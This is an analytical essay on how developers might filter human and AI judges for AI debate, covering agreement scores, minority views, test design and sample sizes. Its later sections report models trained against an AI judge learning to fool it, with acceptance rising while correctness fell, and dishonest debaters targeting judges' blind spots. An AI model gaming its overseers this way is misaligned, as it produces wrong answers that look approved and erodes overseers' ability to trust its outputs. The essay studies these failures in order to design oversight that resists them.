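AI developers already use agreement scores to remove people who label data carelessly. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how well this works on subjective questions. They needed datasets that still included the careless labellers, or spammers, and found only two suitable among the 22 they considered. In one, 123 people rated whether chatbot conversations were harmful, and the dataset's creators had identified 19 as spammers. In the other, 207 online workers answered 16 questions about their working lives, and 40 were spammers.

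Fleisig and colleagues ranked the labellers in three ways, one of which was average agreement with everyone else, corrected for chance. They then removed more and more people from the bottom of each ranking. On the chatbot data, filtering by agreement did slightly better than removing nobody when it removed fewer than 10% of the labellers, and it worked best at 2% to 4%. On the workers' survey, no method ever beat removing nobody. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of the labellers, the average answers moved away from those of the genuine labellers, because the filters were removing people with unusual opinions.

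The filters did badly because most real spammers didn't click at random, which is the behavior agreement scores are good at detecting. Most gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, like the careless judge who always votes yes. When the researchers simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer, using the agreement score was worse than using no score at all.

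Kurvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that stricter cuts worked better. Their questions had right answers, and the people who disagreed with others were usually wrong. On subjective questions, disagreement is often a real difference of opinion. A developer could therefore reasonably use a strict cut for debates about facts, but should remove only a few of the lowest scorers, if anyone, for debates about values. The evidence for the 5% figure comes from just two datasets, and Fleisig and colleagues caution that the spammer labels may contain mistakes.

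Developers can also lose minority views by dropping questions instead of people. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset for training AI systems on human preferences, a small group of PhD students compared outputs, and the researchers removed 15% of the samples because the students couldn't agree. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) replaces any sample on which two native speakers can't resolve their disagreement, even though the test is about values. If developers did this with debates, every judge would look more reliable because the contested questions would be gone.

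### Why developers might filter anyway

Leaving a pool unfiltered does not make it neutral. Between 15% and 19% of the labellers in the two datasets were spammers, and their answers counted as much as anyone's. The pool also depends on who volunteers. Most of the mock jurors in the death-qualification experiment had answered newspaper advertisements. The researchers accepted nearly anyone eligible for jury service, but 93% of the jurors were white and 65% were women.

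Careless judges do more harm in debate than in a survey, where they mostly add noise to an average. A debater can learn what persuades someone who only skims and use it in every debate. A minority may suffer most, since a judge who isn't following the argument has little to go on except first impressions and popular opinion. The question is whether developers can remove careless and gullible judges without removing people for their views.

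### Four remedies

**Scoring judges only on factual questions** removes the most direct source of bias. Adding a few factual questions to the contested ones isn't enough. Suppose half the questions are the contested ones from the earlier example and half are factual ones that the pool gets right 80% of the time. A minority judge would have to be right on 96% of the factual questions to match the score of a majority judge who is right on 80%.

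But facts and values are hard to separate. Whether a police witness is telling the truth is a question of fact, yet the two groups of jurors answered it differently. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes the related point that people's values depend on so many facts about the world that developers can't cleanly separate the two when they train a model. Developers could choose factual questions whose right answers favour each political side equally often. That helps when they score judges against known answers, but when they score judges against the majority, a judge who resists the majority's political errors still loses marks. It is also unclear whether judges who are good at factual debates are good at debates about values.

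**Each group needs its own cut-off and its own reference verdict.** Keeping the top half of each group in the example would leave 40 majority judges and 10 minority judges. But if the score still measured agreement with the whole pool, those 10 would tend to be the minority judges whose verdicts were most like the majority's.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that extends Dawid and Skene's approach by estimating a separate right answer for each group on every question. It counts labellers as competent if they usually give their own group's answer. In simulations with 150 labellers, split 80% to 20% between two groups, its estimates of competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard model that assumes one right answer for everyone. The simulations favoured the new model because everyone in a group held the same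 opinions. On real data, it improved predictions of how different groups rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, where opinions seemed to vary more between individuals than between groups.

Recovering a small group's opinions takes many more verdicts. When the minority made up 30% of the labellers, five labels per question were enough to recover its opinions with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per question gave lower accuracy. If five judges from the earlier pool read each debate, about a third of the debates would have no minority judge. Developers would also have to decide which groups matter and collect personal information about every judge.

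**Rejections and errors by group.** Developers can compare the share of each group that a filter rejects without knowing the right answers. A large gap is a warning but not proof of bias, because one group may really be less accurate on the test questions. To find out, developers need to see what kinds of mistakes each group makes. Cowan and colleagues designed their memory test to show this, giving each question one wrong answer that favoured the prosecution, one that favoured the defence and one that was neutral. Death-qualified and excludable jurors did not differ significantly in which side their mistakes favoured, so the gap in their verdicts probably didn't come from remembering the trial differently.

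Where the groups do disagree, a developer can look at who disagrees. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) suggests checking whether members of the group a statement targets disagree with the majority about whether it is harmful, since they may know something others don't. It also cautions that only some disagreement comes from better-informed people.

Developers could keep panels mixed by reserving places on each one for different groups. Cowan and colleagues found that members of mixed juries, with two to four excludable jurors among the twelve, remembered 9.2 of the 14 pieces of evidence correctly, compared with 8.5 for members of entirely death-qualified juries. The difference remained when they compared only the death-qualified members of each kind of jury, so it came from serving alongside excludable jurors and not from those jurors' own memories. But the difference was small, the study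 had 19 juries, and the analysis treated jurors who had talked to each other for an hour as independent. None of the juries reached a verdict in that hour, so the experiment can't show whether mixed juries decide better. Mixed panels of AI judges also gained more from discussion than uniform ones in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

A place on the panel doesn't guarantee a judge much influence. One minority judge among five will usually be outvoted, so it helps to record how the panel split as well as who won.

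### What "reliable" can mean when the question is about values

A reliable judge is usually right on factual questions, but on a question about values, two people may understand every argument and still disagree without either being mistaken. Irving and Askell expect some moral disagreements to survive any amount of reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also mentions answers that may be right only within a community. In a trust game, for example, one player receives money from another and decides how much to return. Returning at least half may be the right thing to do in one community, while another may have a different rule. Researchers could learn a community's rule by asking its members what a player *should* return. A judge who is reliable about one community's norm can be unreliable about another's.

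Another possible meaning is consistency. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) had 145 people rate the beauty of images, a question with no correct answer. It showed some images twice and flagged people whose two ratings were unusually far apart, along with people who gave nearly everything the same rating. Quality checks of this kind removed 16 people. In the example of the 100 judges, a test like this would treat the majority and the minority alike, and it would catch the careless judge who always votes yes. It would not catch a prejudiced judge who votes consistently.

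Prejudice is partly testable, because people who disagree about the right answer may still agree about what should not affect it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés that were randomly assigned names that sounded white or African American. The name changed the chance of a reply. Most people would accept that it shouldn't, even though nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called. A developer could give judges pairs of debates that differ only in such a detail and score them on how often their verdict changes. A judge who relied on a factual claim should also be willing to reconsider after learning that it was false, whatever the judge's values.

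Judges who pass all these tests will still sometimes disagree. Irving and Askell want an AI system to recognise when a question depends on a disagreement between people, and then to choose an action that is reasonable either way, ask for more deliberation or do nothing. They admit that doing nothing may not be the best choice. In a dispute over whether to change a law, it favours people who want to keep the law as it is. But the system can recognise a disagreement only if the verdicts it learns from still contain one. In the example, the filter reduced the share of "no" verdicts from 38% to about 31%, and a panel that once had 20 dissenters in 100 would have one in 50.

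## How to test a filter against known answers

To find out whether a filter picks better judges, developers have to test it on questions whose answers they know. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI models assessed 60 debates, and only 38.3% of its decisions were unanimous. Without known answers, nobody could tell whether the majority or the dissenters were right, so the researchers did not rely on the jury for their main findings. For the same reason, nobody could have checked whether a filter ranked those judges correctly.

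### The experiment

Suppose a developer has 200 candidate judges and wants to know whether agreement with the rest of the pool identifies the better ones. The experiment could go like this:

1. Write down the filter, the number of judges it will keep and the results that would count as failure.
2. Find 200 questions with known answers and stage a debate on each. Randomly choose 100 debates for scoring the judges and save the other 100 as fresh debates.
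3. Have each candidate judge 20 of the scoring debates alone, without learning the right answers. Each debate then gets about 40 verdicts.
4. Have someone who doesn't know the answers calculate the filter scores and pick the top 50 judges.
5. Pick two more groups of 50 for comparison, one at random and one by accuracy on the same scoring debates. A judge can be in more than one group.
6. Have all 200 candidates judge 20 fresh debates each, and compare the groups' accuracy.

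The rejected candidates have to judge the fresh debates too. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether the filter rejected good judges, or compare the kinds of mistakes different groups of people make.

Random selection shows what results the developer would get without a filter, and selection by past accuracy shows what is possible using known answers. The table gives the expected results if the candidates' true accuracy follows a bell curve with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 8 points.

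| How the developer picks 50 of the 200 judges | Expected accuracy on fresh debates |
|---|---|
| At random | 80% |
| By a filter score that correlates at 0.4 with true accuracy | 84% |
| By measured accuracy on 20 debates | 87% |
| By true accuracy, if anyone knew it | 90% |

This filter achieves about 60% of the gain from using known answers. Kenton and colleagues used a similar measure for debate training, which raised the debater's peak accuracy by about 2 percentage points, or 45% of the gap between training on a judge's verdicts alone and training on the right answers.

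Past accuracy is a demanding benchmark for a filter. On the same assumptions, a score that correlates at 0.4 with true accuracy ranks judges only as well as checking five of each judge's verdicts against an answer key, and developers could easily write five questions with known answers. They might still use a truth-free filter because they can run it on the debates they care about, which may be quite unlike any question with an answer key.

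### Choosing the questions

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists nine criteria for the questions in a debate experiment, the last two of which are optional or ideal:

- The experimenters know the right answer.
- The wrong answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't know the right one beforehand.
- The debaters know more than the judge.
- A complete proof of the answer is too long to fit in the debate.
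- The judge can check some of the facts.
- The debaters don't give themselves away, for example by their tone of voice or by taking longer to make up a lie.
- There are enough questions, judges and debaters for reliable statistics.
- The questions involve a known human bias.
- The task resembles the work that people want AI to do.

Several of these requirements conflict. When a question's answer is easy to establish, the judge often already knows it or a short proof can settle it. Realistic questions are harder to find in large numbers than artificial ones, and every further restriction makes them scarcer.

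Irving and Askell describe two kinds of debate with known answers. In one, the debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge sees only the rectangles they draw on it and one pixel that each reveals at the end. Pictures are in endless supply, and the judge can't guess the answer. But the task is unrealistic, and a judge can expose the liar by asking both debaters to name as many details as they can in 15 seconds. In the other, two experts debate a question from their field before a layperson. This is much more realistic, but experts are expensive, they may be bad at lying, and the "known" answer is only what people in the field agree on.

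Testing a filter requires many verdicts from each judge, so earlier debates can influence later verdicts. Carro and colleagues avoided this by giving each participant only one debate. A filter test can't do that, but developers can limit the influence by not giving a judge the same topic twice.

The test should also include questions that most judges get wrong. Agreement scores fail on those questions, so an experiment with few of them would make the filter look better than it is. If 20 of the 100 fresh debates were on such questions, each judge would see about four of them. Four verdicts are too few to assess one judge, but the 50 selected judges would together give about 200, enough to show whether the filter had picked people who make the same mistakes as most judges.

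### How many verdicts it takes

Telling two judges apart takes many more verdicts than most experiments collect. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and another 70%. The developer accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of verdicts needed from each judge is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290.

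At five minutes per debate, this takes each judge 24 hours. If both judges read the same debates and exactly one judge is right in a fifth of them, about 155 debates are enough.

Shorter records exaggerate the differences between judges. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) uses a standard model from psychological testing in which a person's score is the sum of true skill and random error. People with very high scores tend to have had good luck as well as skill, so their next scores are usually closer to the average, an effect called regression toward the mean.

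Suppose again that true accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and a judge gets 19 of 20 debates right, or 95%. The variance due to skill is 0.08² = 0.0064. The variance due to luck over 20 debates is 0.8 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.008. Skill therefore accounts for 0.0064 / 0.0144, or about 44%, of the variance in scores, and the best estimate of the judge's true accuracy is

80% + 0.44 × (95% − 80%) ≈ 87%.

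The 50 judges with the best scores on the first 20 debates would average more than 90% on them but only about 87% on the next 20, so the fresh debates are essential. The perfect records of the best judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment probably overstate their accuracy in a similar way.

Luck had a large effect on real forecasters too. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu divided a tournament's 188 questions into the half that resolved first and the half that resolved later. Across 326 people, accuracy on one half correlated with accuracy on the other at only 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the measure. People had forecast an average of only about 14 questions each. They had also chosen which questions to answer, so the researchers had to adjust for difficulty. Assigning debates to judges at random avoids most of that problem.

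Testing a filter is easier than ranking individual judges because luck largely averages out over a group. With 50 selected judges, 150 rejected ones and 20 fresh debates each, the experiment above has an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gain over random selection. Detecting a 2-point gain would take about 800 candidates. The number of different debates also matters, because if all 200 candidates judged the same 20, the result might depend on a few unusual ones.

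Human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, and differed less from each other in debates, so a filter may find fewer unreliable judges there. Most of the wrong verdicts in debates came from the honest debater performing poorly, mainly by choosing bad quotations, which no filter for judges can correct. But the researchers attributed 25 of the wrong verdicts in debates at least partly to a judge who misread the debate or missed important evidence, and a filter might help with those.

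### Why a good filter can look weak

Even a perfect filter would sometimes seem to pick the wrong judge, because luck affects the test used to check it. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) measured a limit of this kind in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*. They had 100 people answer 30 trivia questions in each of several categories, such as basketball or classic rock, and describe pictures related to those categories. Another 160 people read descriptions by two of the participants and guessed which one had scored higher on the trivia. They were right 65% of the time with one description from each participant and 74% with twelve from each.

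Bower and colleagues randomly divided the trivia questions in half to find out how well anyone could do. The person who did better on one half also did better on the other only 79% of the time, so the readers' 74% is much closer to the practical ceiling than to chance.

Luck affects both halves, so someone who knew exactly how knowledgeable each person was could do somewhat better than 79%. But no filter can predict who will make lucky guesses on the test that checks it.

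The ceiling would probably be lower for debate judges, who may differ from one another less than people differ in their knowledge of basketball. If we took two judges from the pool in the earlier example, the one who did better on 20 debates would also do better on another 20 only about 65% of the time, leaving out ties. Even picking the judge with the higher true accuracy would raise this to only about 73%.

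Correlations shrink for the same reason. A filter score that has a correlation of 0.4 with true accuracy would have a correlation of only about 0.27 with accuracy measured on 20 debates. Developers should correct for this before concluding that a filter is weak. They should also report the uncorrected correlation, because the correction magnifies any error in it.

### From answered questions to unanswered ones

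A filter that passes this test works on questions like those in the test. It will help on questions that nobody can answer only if judging skill carries over to them. Irving and Askell consider this carryover necessary for trusting debate as an alignment method.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the best judges of debates in one subject are also the best in another. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* acknowledges that the New York University results come from only one domain. Carro and colleagues asked follow-up questions after some debates, but these tested whether a corrected belief carried over rather than whether judging skill did.

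Bower and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect evidence. Knowledge varied a lot between subjects, with people answering 73% of questions correctly in the categories they had chosen as their strongest and 57% in categories assigned at random. But readers' own knowledge correlated only weakly (0.23) with how well they could tell who knew more. This fits the idea that assessing what other people say is partly a separate skill.

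Knowledge did help in one way, because more knowledgeable readers gave less credit for false details. Less knowledgeable readers were impressed by specific details whether or not they were true. They might, for instance, credit someone for naming Stephen King as the writer of *Jurassic Park*, which Michael Crichton wrote. Only 14% of the specific statements were false, and nobody was trying to deceive the readers. A dishonest debater could invent convincing details, so subject knowledge may matter more in a debate.

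The best choice of AI judge seems to depend on the task. The system in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) picks judges separately for each item, and it did better than fixed juries of the judges that performed best on the task overall. A filter that ranks AI judges once and uses that ranking everywhere may therefore lose some of its benefit.

Developers can test whether judging skill transfers between subjects by holding out each subject in turn. For example, they could select judges by their scores on debates about medicine, engineering and history, then measure those judges' accuracy on debates about law. If judging skill is completely general, accuracy on 20 medical debates should predict accuracy on 20 legal debates as well as it predicts accuracy on another 20 medical ones, which would be a correlation of 0.44 in the earlier pool. If the correlation between medicine and law were only 0.15,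 picking judges by their medical verdicts would raise accuracy in legal debates by about 2 points instead of 7. With 200 judges, chance could move such a correlation by about 0.14 in either direction.

Developers should also hold out harder questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used AI judges to detect solutions that reach the right answer without using the skill the problem was meant to test. The judges tended to miss these on problems they couldn't solve themselves, a weakness that a test of easier problems would not have revealed. Developers could score judges on questions that a graduate student can answer, then test them on questions that take a specialist. If the filter's benefit shrinks steadily as the questions get harder, developers have little reason to expect any benefit on questions that no specialist can answer.

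Another option is to stage debates about the results of experiments that are still under way. AI judges couldn't recall the answers from their training data, because nobody would know them yet, and the developer could mark the verdicts a few months later. This works only for questions that an experiment will soon settle.

### Debaters who learn to exploit the judge

The test so far uses fixed debates, but training changes the debaters. Irving and Askell warn that honesty might win in an experiment with randomly chosen debaters, even though debaters with more practice would learn to lie successfully. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. Testing a filter this way means letting debaters search for the answer that best persuades the selected judges, then checking whether it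 is true.

Michael and colleagues found evidence that greater skill at arguing makes judges more accurate in debates, where the honest side also improves, and less accurate in consultancies. But we can't tell from a judge's accuracy with weak debaters which effect will dominate during training.

Training a model to satisfy an AI judge can make the judge accept more of its answers even as fewer of them are right. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models individually, with no opponent, to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding them when an AI judge considered the answer correct. The judge didn't see the right answer and didn't change during training. With one judge, the share of a model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 25%. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more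 than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge.

The table shows seven judges that Wang used to train the same small model. The middle column gives the probability, before training, that the judge rated a random right answer above a random wrong one. The last column shows how much training increased the judge's acceptance of wrong answers, on a scale from 0% (no increase) to 100% (it accepted all of them).

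| Judge | Telling right from wrong before training | How far training fooled it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 89% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 67% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 76% | 83% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 76% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 74% | 98% |

Judges that started out more accurate were usually harder to fool. Across all 12 combinations, the correlation was −0.69, with a margin of error from −0.94 to −0.14. This suggests that filtering for accuracy also selects for some resistance to exploitation. But three judges that an ordinary accuracy test would have rated about equal, at 83% or 84%, ended up between 67% and 85%.

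Wang also looked for a better way to predict which judges training would fool. The most promising of eight candidate measures had a correlation of 0.95 with the outcome across the first eight combinations, compared with 0.76 for the measure in the table. Wang then fixed the prediction method before trying it on three new judges. The new measure ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while the older measure ordered all three correctly. Three judges are too few to decide between the measures, since random guessing would put them in the right order one time in six. But the result shows why developers who compare many filters should test the best one again on new judges.

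These experiments used small models, simple problems and judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. Kenton and colleagues found that an opponent can also help. But they note that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, even as the solutions became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues think players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

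A filter test should therefore include a round in which the debaters adapt to the judges. The developer could train one pair of debaters against the selected judges and another against randomly chosen judges, then measure how much each group of judges' accuracy falls on fresh questions. Each group needs its own debaters because tricks that work on one judge may not work on another. When Wang showed a Llama judge wrong answers optimized to fool the smallest Qwen judge, few fooled the Llama judge. Those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges fooled it somewhat more often.

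Training the debaters against human judges would take too many verdicts. Researchers could instead train them against a model that imitates the selected judges, then show the resulting debates to the real judges. People could also play the debaters and practise against the selected judges, learning after each debate which arguments had worked.

Besides accuracy, it is useful to measure how much a procedure favours truth-telling over deception, as *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) does. If a judge is right 80% of the time and the winner of each debate gets one point, an honest debater averages 0.8 points and a dishonest one 0.2. If this 0.6-point advantage shrinks during training, the debaters have less incentive to be honest.

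### Juries with different blind spots

In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute argues that selecting judges one at a time can't protect against a weakness they all share. If a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris proposes a jury of several people as a partial remedy. This helps if their errors are largely unrelated, but if they share a bias, combining their votes can make the error worse. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

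A simple example shows how much diversity among judges could matter. Suppose there are three types of judge, each with a different blind spot. A judge is right 20% of the time when the debate depends on their own blind spot and 80% of the time otherwise. A dishonest debater has learned to target one of these blind spots.

| Who decides | Chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|
| One judge with that blind spot | 20% |
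| Majority of three judges with that blind spot | 10% |
| Majority of three judges, one of each type | 70% |

An agreement filter could turn the third kind of jury into the second if most of the pool had the same blind spot. A filter could also raise the average judge's accuracy and still produce worse juries, so the experiment should compare juries drawn from the selected judges with juries drawn at random, as well as comparing individual judges.

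It is unclear how much the blind spots of real judges differ. Encouragingly, Wang's Llama judge resisted many of the answers that fooled a Qwen judge. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident mistakes by a specialised judging model, and in 82 of them the median verdict of three language models from different companies was the same wrong answer. Juries did not reliably beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of questions.

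Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped mixed AI panels, but they found no significant improvement from enlarging panels from three judges to seven. They didn't test voting in mixed panels, and their debaters defended assigned statements instead of searching for the judges' weaknesses. So the case for using diverse juries against debaters who adapt still rests mainly on theory.

### When to reject a filter

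The developer should decide before the experiment how large a gain would justify using the filter, for example 2 points over random selection. Any of these results would then be a reason to reject it:

- **The gain is too small.** The selected judges do no better than random ones on fresh debates, and the margin of error rules out a gain of 2 points.
- **The filter favours a shared error.** The selected judges do better on ordinary questions but worse than random ones on questions that most people get wrong. Trained debaters will look for exactly those questions, so a higher average doesn't make up for this.
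- **The gain doesn't carry over.** It disappears on held-out subjects or on harder questions.
- **The selected judges are easier to exploit.** After debaters have trained against each group, the selected judges are less accurate than the random ones.
- **Juries get worse.** Panels of selected judges make more mistakes than panels of random ones.
- **A short test works better.** Judges chosen by a few questions with known answers do better than the filter's choices even on held-out subjects and harder questions. The developer should then use the test.

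If the measured gain is 1 point with a margin of error of 3 points either way, the result is inconclusive, and the filter could be useless, harmful or worth using. Finding out which requires more judges and debates. Until then, the developer has no good reason to prefer the judges the filter picks over judges picked at random.
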